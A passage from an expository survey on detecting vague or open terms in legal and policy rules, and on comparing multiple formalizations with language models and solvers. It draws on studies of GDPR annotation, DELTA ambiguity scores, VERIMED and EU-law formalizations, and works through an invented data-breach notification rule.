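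*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) compared a longer list with a language model on 20 Greek laws. The list had 47 patterns for vague phrases, such as "reasonable period", and 12 for clauses that leave a matter to a minister's later decision. The list found 214 instances, and the model, Llama 3.3, found 312. The two methods overlapped by more than 70% on vague terms and these delegations. The model's extra findings were mainly circular references and contradictory clauses, which have no typical phrase to search for. Experts had not yet checked either set, so some of the extra findings may be false alarms.

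### Asking a language model

*Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton et al., 2025) is the most direct test of language models on this task. Guitton and colleagues use "open-texture" for vague, ambiguous, under-specified and abstract terms, which is roughly the range of "open term". They had gpt-3.5-turbo and llama-2-70b-chat identify such terms in the GDPR and asked 12 annotators to assess the output. The F1 score was 0.84 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 0.67 for llama-2-70b-chat. They also tried four other models with six different prompts to see how sensitive the findings were. They concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo could replace or complement human annotators, but found, as in earlier work, that annotators agreed little about which terms are open.

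The F1 score combines two quantities. Precision P is the share of flagged terms that really are open, and recall R is the share of open terms that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.75 has an F1 score of 0.84, and so does a model with the two figures swapped. But the two models are very different tools for formalization. The first misses a quarter of the open terms, and each missed term can enter the code as a silent choice. The second finds nearly all of them, but one in four of its flags is false and wastes a reader's time. The F2 score, a common variant that gives recall more weight, is 0.78 for the first model and 0.90 for the second.

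Both main models date from 2023 and are several generations behind current ones. Newer models probably do better, but the later studies do not measure by how much. Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, asked GPT-4.1 to list the ambiguities in Amazon's return policy and had two experts check each one against the text. The experts agreed with each other in 84.62% of cases. This kind of check can remove bad proposals, but it can't measure recall, because nobody counted the ambiguities GPT-4.1 missed. The Greek comparison also lacks a recall figure.

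### There is no agreed list to score against

Measuring recall requires a complete list of the open terms, but people disagree about which terms are open. In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), an earlier experiment by the same research group, twenty law students worked in ten pairs on parts of four European legal texts, including the GDPR and the European Convention on Human Rights. Each student first marked open terms alone, guided by questions such as whether a word lacks a single numerical threshold, lacks a single definition or carries a value judgement. Agreement in this first round was not far above chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.24.

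In the second round, students saw their partner's words and said whether they agreed with them. The average kappa rose to 0.70. Much of the first-round difference therefore seems to come from oversight, since people often accept a term as open once somebody points it out. Some students may also have deferred to their partners. To test for this, the researchers compared how often students chose each question in the two rounds. The averages were similar, but that does not rule out a few pairs accepting each other's lists without judging them.

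The number of open terms depends on whether the list is strict or generous. The strict list contains the 106 different words that both members of a pair marked independently, and the generous list contains the 761 that at least one student marked. A program that found exactly the 761 words would have a precision of 14% against the strict list, and one that found exactly the 106 would have a recall of 14% against the generous list. In the GDPR, 48% of clauses count as open under the strict list and 74.8% under the generous one.

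The same effect can appear on a small scale in the notification rule. Suppose a model and one annotator, Ana, both mark "promptly", "harm" and "reasonably practicable", while another annotator, Ben, marks "promptly", "affected" and "incident".

| Reference list | Precision of the model | Recall of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's terms | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Ben's terms | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Terms that both marked | 1/3 | 1/1 |
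| Terms that either marked | 3/3 | 3/5 |

The model's output is the same in every row, so a score such as 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers merged the annotators' lists.

Disagreement also depends on what people are looking for. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), law students labeled the parts of 200 EU provisions after more than ten rounds of training. Pairs of students reached a kappa of 0.91 on references to other laws and 0.85 on quantities. Three students reached 0.61 on the wording of exceptions and 0.62 on the text that an exception applies to. After they reconsidered the passages where they differed, these rose to 0.79 and 0.72. Labeling these parts is easier than spotting vague words, so more training is unlikely to produce a single correct list of open terms.

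The generous list is the better starting point for a formalization. *The challenge of open-texture in law* raises the same possibility, because one person's doubt could be enough to start a legal challenge. The counterargument is that a third reviewer would strike out many of the words, and 761 candidates for four texts is a lot to discuss. It helps to collect terms first and filter them afterwards. Several people or models mark terms independently, someone merges the lists, and a term stays if a person can state two defensible readings of it. This need not take a large team. A list made by four annotators flagged 59.9% of clauses, the list made by the twenty students flagged 65.9%, and the two mostly picked out the same clauses.

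### Measuring disagreement over cases

One can also check whether people apply a rule the same way, rather than examine its words. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called DELTA, which defines a rule's ambiguity as the disagreement among a chosen group of raters about a chosen set of cases.

Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? The second question is there because some raters will say no to both when a rule barely touches the case. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a rater's judgement is

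x = (permit + (1 − prohibit)) / 2

This gives 1 for a clear permission, 0 for a clear prohibition and 0.5 for a rater who cannot say. If m is the average of x over all raters, the disagreement on the case is

d = 4 · m · (1 − m)

The quantity 2m(1 − m) is the probability that two randomly drawn raters disagree. Doubling it gives d, which ranges from 0 for consensus to 1 for an even split. The rule's DELTA score is the average of d over all cases.

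Suppose card numbers are stolen and the operator notifies users 30 hours later. Of ten raters, six say the rule permits this, two say it prohibits it, and two say neither. Then m = (6 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.7 and d = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. Dong and colleagues show that d is always the sum of two parts. The first is the average of 4x(1 − x), here 0.20, which measures how undecided individual raters are. The second is four times the variance of x, here 0.64, which measures how far raters contradict each other. So most of the trouble with "promptly" in this case comes from raters reading it differently, and only a little from raters being unable to decide.

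If we add a notice after ten minutes, which everyone accepts, and a notice after a year, which everyone rejects, both have d = 0, so the DELTA score falls to 0.28 although the rule has not changed. Dong and colleagues therefore treat the scores as relative. The scores can be used to rank rules tested on the same cases with the same raters, but a score of 0.28 means nothing on its own.

Because human raters are expensive, Dong and colleagues also simulate them. GPT-5 invents the raters' identities and writes hard cases, choosing where possible cases that comply with one version of a policy and violate another. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers as each rater. To validate the simulation, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech about harm or violence, took 20 real campus controversies as cases, and had 30 American adults rate each policy. The rank correlation between simulated and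 human scores was 0.48, a moderate result from one subject area, on a scale where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

The alternatives did worse. A score based on how concrete the words are, using a dictionary of 40,000 rated English words, had almost no relation to the human scores. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is gave a weak correlation, even when the prompt told it to imagine situations over which people would disagree. Dong and colleagues also wrote 20 policies with misleading wording, designed to make direct ratings fail, and the ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the right order. This result shows that such failures are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

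A test against real disputes is more convincing than one against hired raters. Dong and colleagues cite such a test by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal, who had a language model grade the clarity of prediction-market contracts. The grades predicted which contracts later ended in dispute, with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

DELTA scores a whole rule, so it does not show which word causes the disagreement. One way to find out is to replace a single term, for instance "promptly" with "within 24 hours", and rate the same cases again. The size of the drop in the score indicates how much of the disagreement came from that term. The substitution is only a test, and whoever has authority over the norm decides whether to rewrite it so that interpreters agree.

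### Gaps that no single word marks

Some of the openness in a rule lies in what the text leaves out. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for such gaps in two policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which language models act as customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. The benchmark compares each agent's actions with one correct sequence, which presupposes that the policy determines one. Cao put four questions to every clause. Does it cover the scenario? Does it address edge cases? Does it combine unambiguously with other clauses? Does it rely on something unstated? The answers led to five categories, which apply equally well to the notification rule:

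| Category | What is wrong with the text | Example for the notification rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | Silent on a whole scenario | The incident happens at a contractor that stores the operator's data |
| Silent on edge | Covers the topic but omits a boundary case | A user closed their account before the operator discovered the incident |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give opposite instructions | Another clause forbids emailing users who have opted out of messages |
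| Implicit precondition | Depends on a concept that nobody defined | "Incident" |
| Compositional ambiguity | Unclear whether two clear rules may apply in sequence | The operator may delete old contact records, and then says that notice is impracticable |

The audit found 17 gaps from the text alone, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Cao then checked them against 1,968 runs by three models. Five of the gaps affected how agents behaved, in seven of the 50 airline tasks. One of these five resembles the last row of the table. The airline's policy lets customers with the cheapest tickets upgrade their cabin, and lets customers with better tickets change flights, but does not specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change. Some agents allowed this and others refused.

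Agents succeeded in 37% of attempts on the seven affected tasks and in 51% on the rest. Part of this difference arises because a task counted as affected only if at least one attempt had failed. The benchmark's maintainers revised all seven tasks in the next version, which is better evidence that the policy was at fault. They fixed the tasks one by one without changing the policy, so the upgrade-then-change manoeuvre is now correct in one task and wrong in another.

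No retail task was affected. The retail policy does not specify whether a customer who has modified an order can still cancel it, but the store's software changes the order's status after a modification and then rejects any further change. Cao concludes that the tools close the gap. An auditor of formalizations would add that a programmer closed it by choosing a reading that is not in the policy.

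Borkakoty and colleagues built a benchmark from such gaps. Amazon's policy accepts returns of items in "unused condition" but does not specify whether a shirt tried on at home qualifies. Their ambiguity types include vagueness, references that could point to more than one thing, incompleteness and unclear grouping with "and" or "or". They generated 500 return requests whose outcome depends on at least one ambiguity and kept 40. These contain 2.95 ambiguities on average, but because they were selected for ambiguity, that average is a poor guide to return requests in general. The researchers combined the 40 requests with ten customer personalities to create 400 scenarios.

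For ten of the requests, two people listed every outcome they considered plausible, from a full refund to a refusal, and their lists differed substantially. Answers also differed between language models, though each model's own answers were more consistent. It is therefore better to search for gaps with several models than to ask one model repeatedly, which mostly produces similar answers.

### A limit proved for mathematics

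Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that no AI system can always recognise when a statement is unfit for translation. Their paper is about turning mathematical texts into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They imagine a textbook that lists infinitely many polynomials with integer coefficients, in a way that a program could reproduce. For polynomial number e, the book defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which

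pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark refers to something only if nₑ exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest exception and rₑ is undefined.

For nine or more unknowns, no program can decide for every e whether rₑ is defined, even if it could solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. Deciding whether the equation has a solution for one fixed n is already as hard as the halting problem. A machine that could do this for each n in turn would stop if it reached an n without a solution, but if every n had a solution, it would search forever without being able to confirm that.

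A careless translation hides the problem. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so nₑ does not exist. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses it sets nₑ to 0 and rₑ to 1, and Lean accepts the theorem without warning, much as a rule evaluator gives no warning when it treats a missing fact as false.

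The theorem is about mathematical statements, and Bastounis and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about whether a defined object exists, so it does not show that "promptly" is undetectable. It rules out only a detector that is right about every statement in an infinite family. One that sometimes answers "unknown" is still possible. The corresponding fault in a legal text, such as a reference to "users listed in Schedule 3" in a document with two schedules, is usually easy to check. Vague words pose a different difficulty, because competent readers may disagree about them and there may be no further fact that would settle the disagreement.

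### Marking the notification rule

The invented rule reads: "The operator must promptly notify affected users of an incident that causes harm, unless notification is not reasonably practicable." The terms "promptly", "affected", "harm" and "reasonably practicable" need to be marked as open immediately.

A word list would probably catch "reasonably", which is among the 40 terms that Lebanoff and Liu's workers marked most often. "Promptly" is not among them, but someone drawing up a list for deadlines would think to add it. The list would probably miss "affected" and "harm", because they are ordinary words that don't sound evasive, and including them would flag almost every sentence in a safety policy. But these words determine who gets a message and after which incidents, so missing them does more damage than missing a hedge such as "generally".

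A person or a model that reads the whole sentence should find all four, and probably "incident" as well. Asking Cao's questions then shows that the start of the clock and the scope of the exception are also open. Both belong on the list, even though no specific words in the text mark them.

Before a term goes on the list, someone should look for a definition elsewhere in the document and in any law the document refers to. A defined term may still be open, because its definition can contain open terms. For example, if an operator's glossary defines "harm" as "significant adverse effect", the meaning of "significant" is still open.

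The next step needs more than highlighted words. For each open point it needs at least two readings that a competent person could defend, and a case on which they differ:

| Open point | Defensible readings | Case that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| "promptly" | Within 24 hours; within 72 hours | Notice after 30 hours |
| "affected" | Account holders; anyone whose data leaked | A person whose phone number a friend uploaded |
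| "harm" | Financial loss or injury; also distress | A leak of private messages |
| "reasonably practicable" | Possible at all; possible at proportionate cost | Notice by post that would cost more than the service earns |
| "incident" | Security breaches only; also technical faults | A billing error that charges users twice |
| Start of the clock | The incident; its discovery | A breach that the operator discovers after a month |
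| Effect of "unless" | Cancels the duty; excuses delay | Customer records that are locked for two weeks |

The list should also keep terms that one person marked as open and another closed, along with the definition or argument that closed them. Otherwise the next reviewer will raise them again or assume that nobody ever did. If a marker can't think of a second reading, the entry can stay in the list with that reading left blank, because comparing formalizations sometimes reveals one. The people writing candidate formalizations can then deliberately encode the readings in the middle column and use the cases in the last column to check that the candidates differ.

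## Compare several formalizations of the same rule

A list of open terms contains only what its makers noticed. Comparing formalizations can reveal terms they missed, because the search starts from formulas instead of words. Several people, language models or runs of one model formalize the same rule, and a solver looks for a disagreement case, a set of facts on which two candidates give different verdicts. If it finds one, the candidates interpret the rule differently, even if nobody wrote a comment about it. The method doesn't need a correct formalization to compare against, which helps because most rules don't have one.

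A disagreement case is also easier to judge than a formula. A lawyer who can't read logic can still say whether a notice sent two days after a theft of card numbers came too late.

### D1 and D2 on four cases

To compare two candidates, a solver needs both as conditions on the same facts. For D1 and D2, the facts are whether the incident caused financial loss, injury or distress, whether notice was practicable, and how many hours passed before the notice went out. The operator complies with a candidate if its formula is true:

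```
D1:  (loss or injury) and practicable              →  hours ≤ 24
D2:  (loss or injury or distress) and practicable  →  hours ≤ 72
```

A formula with an arrow is false only if the left side is true and the right side is false. An operator therefore violates D1 only if there was loss or injury, notice was practicable, and more than 24 hours went by. In these four cases, notice was practicable:

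| Facts | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss, notice after 48 hours | Violated | Met |
| Distress only, notice after 100 hours | Met | Violated |
| Distress only, notice after 48 hours | Met, because there is no duty | Met, because notice came within 72 hours |
| Financial loss, notice after 100 hours | Violated | Violated |

The formulas also yield every other case of disagreement. Suppose an operator violates D1 but meets D2. Violating D1 requires loss or injury, practicable notice and a delay of more than 24 hours. On those facts D2 imposes a duty too, so the operator can meet D2 only by sending the notice within 72 hours. The region is:

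```
practicable and (loss or injury) and 24 < hours ≤ 72
```

Now suppose an operator meets D1 but violates D2. Violating D2 requires a delay of more than 72 hours, which also exceeds D1's limit. The operator can then meet D1 only if D1 imposes no duty, so there was neither loss nor injury. D2 requires some harm, which leaves distress:

```
practicable and distress and not loss and not injury and hours > 72
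```

On all other facts, the candidates agree. Neither is stricter throughout, since D1 has the shorter deadline and D2 the wider notion of harm. A comparison therefore has to look both for cases that only D1 forbids and for cases that only D2 forbids. Searching only for the first kind would find the dispute about the deadline but miss the one about distress. If one candidate were stricter throughout, we could order them by strength. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) uses this relation to work out which cases stay in dispute.

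In the third case, the candidates give the same verdict for different reasons, so comparing verdicts doesn't reveal the difference. The difference could still matter. Suppose another rule requires the operator to send a regulator a yearly report of every incident that carried a duty to notify. The distress case would belong in that report under D2 but not under D1. The comparison should therefore also cover intermediate results that other rules rely on, here whether a duty exists.

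### Sampling one model several times

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* presents VERIMED, a tool that Bethel Hall and William Eiers built to run this comparison on software requirements. They tested it on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine.

VERIMED begins with a fixed list of 85 variables. Some are yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an alarm is active, and others are numbers, such as a volume in millilitres. Every prompt contains this list, so the formulas share variable names and the solver can compare them directly. The Australian copyright experiment showed that human coders need such a list too. VERIMED also includes background facts, such as that flow rates can't be negative, to stop the solver from returning impossible cases.

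Next, Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalizes each requirement five times in separate calls. Hall and Eiers set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to 1.0 because variation is useful here. They set it to 0 for tasks where they wanted stable answers.

The Z3 solver then tests every pair of the five formulas in both directions. For formulas A and B, it checks whether either of these can be true:

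```
background and A and not B
background and B and not A
```

Two formulas, A and B, are equivalent if no values satisfy one and violate the other. Otherwise, Z3 returns values that one formula allows and the other forbids. VERIMED flags a requirement if its five formulas are not all equivalent.

One requirement says that the temperature of the dialysis fluid must be within 33 to 40 °C. Hall and Eiers use it to illustrate three possible formulas:

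```
A:  33 < temperature < 40
B:  33 ≤ temperature ≤ 40
C:  33 < temperature ≤ 40
```

Z3 finds that A and B differ at 33 and 40 °C, A and C at 40 °C, and B and C at 33 °C. In each pair, one formula allows everything the other does and a little more, so only one direction of the test succeeds, whereas both directions succeed for D1 and D2.

In a final loop, VERIMED gives the disagreement cases to the model and has it rewrite the requirement, then takes five new samples and repeats until all five agree. VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements before rewriting and none afterward. The new wording went to the user for review.

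The drop from 12 to zero shows that the model now formalizes each sentence consistently. It doesn't show that the sentences mean what their authors intended, since the model itself did the rewriting. The temperature requirement now ends with "inclusive", but "exclusive" would have produced agreement just as well. Some of the other rewrites changed more than an endpoint:

| Original wording | Rewritten wording | Effect |
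|---|---|---|
| A pump doses anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume" | "at exactly the set rate" | The option of dosing by volume has disappeared |
| A limit of 0.3 mL of air applies to a flow of "200 to 400 mL/min" | "greater than 200 mL/min" | At exactly 200, the lower limit of 0.2 mL applies |
| After a certain step the blood pump "cannot be started anymore" | "cannot be started or kept running anymore" | A pump that is already running has to stop |

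Each change may be right, but only someone who knows what the machine is supposed to do can tell, so the rule's meaning depends on the user's review. A reviewer who sees only the polished sentence will probably approve it, because "at exactly the set rate" gives no sign that the original mentioned volume. The reviewer needs to see the original wording and the disagreement cases next to the new version.

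A flag doesn't always indicate an open term either. One of the 12 requirements has the software "put the machine in bypass", and the rewritten version changes little except this phrase, which becomes "activate bypass mode". The two phrases seem to mean the same thing, so the samples may only have used different variables from the list to represent the bypass.

In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) let the user choose the formalization. Their tool, Monty, translates comments about Java code into conditions that a program can check. It keeps one likely formalization that the code satisfies and one that the code violates, then shows the user a concrete case where the two give different results. For example, one comment says that after an element is inserted into a list, the value at that position will be the inserted element. Two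 candidate formalizations differ only when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no value".

Monty also has a language model describe each formula in English and compare the description with the original comment. Both candidates got the full score of 1.0 because the descriptions didn't show how each formula treats null, a difference that only the concrete case exposed. Liu and colleagues simulated the user with a program that had the right answer, so their experiments don't show how well real programmers choose.

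### Comparing nine models on EU law

A fixed list of variables is practical for one machine, but statutes rarely come with such a list, and two models may divide the same article into different conditions. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, therefore let each model choose its own conditions and then look for what the formalizations have in common. They had nine models each formalize ten provisions of EU law, including articles of the GDPR and the AI Act, for a total of 90 formalizations.

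Each formalization is a tree. Its root is a legal consequence, such as "AI practice is prohibited", and each branch combines conditions with "and" or "or", possibly negated. The prompt instructed models to build the checklist that a lawyer would use and forbade comments in the labels. One of its examples of a bad label includes a remark that a condition is ambiguous but mostly accepted. The output therefore had no place to mark a term as open, so a choice of meaning could be detected only by comparing formalizations.

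Claude Opus 4.6 then grouped conditions that express the same legal concept across the nine trees. For each pair of trees, a program takes the most detailed concepts that both contain and treats them as yes-or-no variables. Vernie and Grabmair call this shared set the interface. The program leaves anything more detailed out of the comparison.

They explain the procedure with an invented rule on keeping personal data. A company may keep data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule then lists two grounds, an expired retention period and a request for erasure, without "and" or "or" between them. Tree A requires deletion if either ground applies. Tree B requires deletion only if both do, and it also distinguishes several ways of making a request. A has no counterpart to these, so the interface consists of the legal basis b, the expired period p and the request e:

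```
A:  may keep = b and not (p or e)
B:  may keep = b and not (p and e)
```

The trees disagree when there is a legal basis and exactly one ground applies. For example, a hospital has a legal basis for holding a patient's records, and the retention period expired last month, but the patient hasn't requested erasure. Under A the hospital must delete the records, and under B it may keep them.

#### Minimal patterns

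A solver can return thousands of disagreement cases that differ only in irrelevant details. Vernie and Grabmair reduce them to minimal patterns, which logicians call prime implicants. A minimal pattern is a set of facts that guarantees a disagreement whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any fact were removed.

Suppose the solver compares D1 and D2 and first finds a case with financial loss, injury and distress, in which notice was practicable and went out after 48 hours. The program then tries to drop one fact at a time. It can drop distress and then injury, because the verdicts still differ without them. It has to keep financial loss, since without any harm the operator would comply with both candidates. The resulting pattern is financial loss, practicable notice, and a delay of more than 24 and at most 72 hours.

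The program excludes this pattern and searches again until no disagreement remains. For D1 and D2 it would find two more patterns. One differs only in having injury instead of loss, and the other is distress without loss or injury, with practicable notice after more than 72 hours. For the EU provisions, pairs that disagreed had between 1 and 58,283 such patterns.

#### Agreement that comes from comparing too little

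Nine formalizations of a provision form 36 pairs, so the ten provisions gave 360 pairs. Vernie and Grabmair measured each pair's coverage, roughly the share of the two trees' concepts that the comparison includes. Of the pairs with coverage below 0.2, 97% were equivalent, mostly because the comparison included so few concepts on which the trees could differ. Vernie and Grabmair therefore kept only the 304 pairs with coverage of at least 0.4, about half of which were equivalent.

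Among the pairs they kept, coverage barely correlated with the number of disagreement patterns (rank correlation 0.09). Even in the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage, only 42% were equivalent. Two trees can contain nearly the same concepts and still combine them differently, as A and B do in the retention example.

Disagreement rates also varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other models in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5 did so in 32%. Vernie and Grabmair warn against reading these rates as a ranking, because a model that disagrees with the others may be the one that is right. Each model formalized each provision only once, so some differences between models could come from random variation in sampling.

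The method would probably miss the disagreements between D1 and D2. The formulas may contain only variables from the interface, so distress would drop out because it has no counterpart in D1. The two deadlines would appear in the trees as "notice within 24 hours" and "notice within 72 hours". If the matching model groups them as one concept, prompt notice, they become a single variable and the difference between them is lost. If it doesn't, both drop out. Shared numerical variables, as in VERIMED, work better for rules with deadlines or amounts.

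#### Two disputes in plain language

Vernie and Grabmair selected 148 representative patterns from the remaining pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into short stories that a lawyer could judge. One story concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans AI systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the story, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces.

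The system is prohibited under the formalizations by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3, but not under those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5. The second group treats law enforcement as enough for the exception, while the first also requires that the data was acquired lawfully. The ninth model's tree did not contain this choice. The verdicts follow from the trees, so they don't show what the models would have answered if asked about the case directly.

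Legal commentators disagree about the structure of the same clause. Vernie and Grabmair report, without taking a side, that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, whereas civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading. Someone who commissioned only one of these formalizations would get a firm answer to a question that specialists dispute.

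The other story exposed a clear mistake in Kimi K2.5's formalization. Under the EU directive on unfair contract terms, a term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. The directive treats terms that the seller drafted in advance as not negotiated, and a seller who claims otherwise about a standard term has to prove it. Kimi K2.5 counted a term as not negotiated only if the seller had both drafted it in advance and failed to prove negotiation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 accepted either condition.

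In the story, during a sign-up meeting, a gym manager improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer can't influence the clause, and the manager can't prove that the two of them negotiated it. Under Kimi's formalization the clause is not unfair, because nobody drafted it in advance. Vernie and Grabmair conclude that Kimi's "and" is wrong, since the rule about proof protects the customer and is not an additional requirement.

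A solver only finds facts on which two formulas differ, so it can't distinguish the dispute over the AI Act from this mistake. A lawyer has to sort the disagreement cases into errors to correct and readings to report. The lawyer also has to trust that each story matches the pattern behind it, which Vernie and Grabmair did not separately test.

### Compare verdicts as well as structure

Reviewers can compare two formalizations more quickly by looking at them side by side than by computing their verdicts. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, tested how far reviewers can rely on structure. The Dutch government runs a portal where people can check whether an activity such as building a wind turbine requires a permit. Experts built the portal's decision models by hand, and Graus had GPT-5.1 rebuild 95 of them from the legal text.

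For 58 of the models, Graus gave the generated version the same inputs and outputs as the original and ran both on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in total. On average, the results matched for 51 to 53% of the combinations. Graus also scored the structural similarity of the two networks of decisions, with a maximum score of 1.

A model for wind-turbine noise scored 0.85 for structure but gave the same result as the original for only 30% of inputs. A model for alarm installations scored 0.37 but gave the same result as the original for every input. GPT-5.1 had left out steps from the alarm model that only passed a value along, and two inputs that didn't affect the outcome. Of the generated models with a structural score of at least 0.5, 36% agreed with the original on fewer than half of the inputs.

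These results fit the 0.09 correlation that Vernie and Grabmair found, although Graus compared each generated model with a reference, while Vernie and Grabmair compared models with one another. Someone who reads two formalizations side by side may worry about harmless differences in layout and overlook an "and" that should be an "or".

The share of matching verdicts can mislead too, so the list of disagreement patterns is more useful. For D1 and D2, loss, injury, distress and practicability combine in 16 ways, or 48 when the delay is divided into up to 24 hours, 24 to 72 hours, and longer. The candidates disagree in seven of these, six in the middle period and one in the longest, so they agree in 85% of combinations. But if most of an operator's incidents involve stolen card numbers and lead to notice on the second day, the candidates disagree about most real cases. Graus also notes that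 the test gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones.

### Mistakes and readings that every candidate shares

Comparing formalizations can reveal only where they differ. In the case about unfair terms, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 differed on "and" and "or", but they shared another mistake. Both defined a non-negotiated term as one drafted in advance, although the directive makes advance drafting only a standard case and leaves room for others. No set of facts makes the two formalizations give different results on this point. Vernie and Grabmair noticed the mistake only because they were reading the formalizations closely for another reason.

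#### Why voting makes this worse

Many systems sample several formalizations and keep the most frequent one. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* describes a programming task where this fails. The program must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Out of 30 formulas by Qwen3.6-Flash, eight shared a mistake that allowed −1 even when such a position existed, and five were correct, so a vote selects the mistake.

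Voting accepted a formula for 73% of the programming tasks in HumanEval+, which includes this task, although the models had produced a correct one for only 39%. Voting causes a further problem when a norm has open terms, because it may discard a minority reading that a court would adopt. Detecting silent resolution requires keeping every group of equivalent formulas and comparing the groups.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a commercial product that combines both approaches. The product translates a company's uploaded policy into logical rules and checks chatbot answers against them. Several models independently translate each question and answer into logic, and the confidence score is the share of models whose translations are equivalent. If agreement falls below a threshold the customer sets, the product returns up to two competing interpretations and up to two scenarios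 that show how they differ.

This comparison covers the questions and answers. For the policy, AWS provides a report that links each rule to statements in the source document and scores the rule's accuracy. If the translation of the policy turns "promptly" into 24 hours, every model that checks an answer will use 24 hours, and even full agreement among them is no evidence for that choice. A customer who wants to find such choices has to compare several translations of the policy too.

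#### Readings that rarely or never appear

A single model can produce the same reading again and again. In the task about an empty word from the same study of formal languages, Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 22 usable formulas. Thirteen had one reading of the empty word, and only two had the main alternative. If a reading appears in 2 of 22 samples on average, the chance that five independent samples all miss it is

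(20/22)⁵ ≈ 0.62.

With 30 samples, the chance falls to about 6%. VERIMED's five samples find readings that the model chooses often, but they can easily miss a rarer one, and no number of samples will produce a reading that the model never chooses. When all five agree, a reviewer learns that this model strongly prefers one reading. That could be because the sentence is clear or because the model has a habit of reading it that way.

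Using more models helps, but their errors aren't independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

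These questions had correct answers, and the study doesn't measure how often models read "harm" the same way. Still, if the pattern carries over, replacing weak candidates with stronger ones may reduce disagreement without reducing the number of silent choices.

Changing the formal language can also reveal differences. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* has a program build two notations for each task, designed so that formulas in one can't copy the structure of formulas in the other. This exposed the rare reading of the empty word, but the gain across all tasks was modest. On HumanEval+, when two formulas were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way in 25.2% of pairs from a single language and 21.9% of pairs across the two notations. On a harder set of tasks, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

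#### Gaps in the shared vocabulary

A shared list of variables makes comparison possible but also limits what it can find. D1 and D2 both use the variable `hours`, so adding more candidates with the same variable would not reveal that the rule leaves open when the clock starts. Hall and Eiers ran into a similar limit when they put one fault into each of the 64 dialysis requirements and compared the faulty versions with the originals. The comparison exposed 63 of the faults, but in the remaining case the variables couldn't express how the faulty version differed from the original.

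Without a shared list of concepts, a model has to match them, and its errors affect the result. If it treats "distress" and "injury" as the same concept, the comparison misses a real dispute. If it fails to match two names for the same concept, the comparison loses part of both trees. Vernie and Grabmair tested three models as matchers, with five runs each on three provisions, and chose Claude Opus 4.6 because it was the most consistent. GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent groupings for Article 5 of the AI Act, and Qwen 3.6-plus produced no valid grouping for it.

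Consistency doesn't prove accuracy, as Vernie and Grabmair acknowledge. When they inspected the groupings by hand, most seemed right, but some concepts that belonged together were separated. They had no correct answers to score against, because two lawyers might also disagree about which conditions match. A person who compares only a few candidates can check the matches by hand before relying on the solver's output.

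#### Checks from outside the comparison

A round-trip check can't catch a shared reading. In this check, a model translates a formula back into English and formalizes the English again, and a solver compares the two formulas. All 64 dialysis requirements passed. But the English version of D1 would say "within 24 hours", and anyone formalizing that sentence would write 24 again. The check can show that a formula keeps its meaning through translation, but it can't reveal a silent choice already in the formula.

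Evidence from outside the candidate formalizations can expose an error they all share. Bae, for example, compared Korean company rules with the companies' own disclosures, a check that would have worked even if every candidate had agreed. Bae also cites Coppola, who found that competing readings of Italian electoral law give different lists of elected deputies on the 2022 data, and that one reading reproduces the official result. An operator could test its formalization against a regulator's past decisions on late notices, if there are any.

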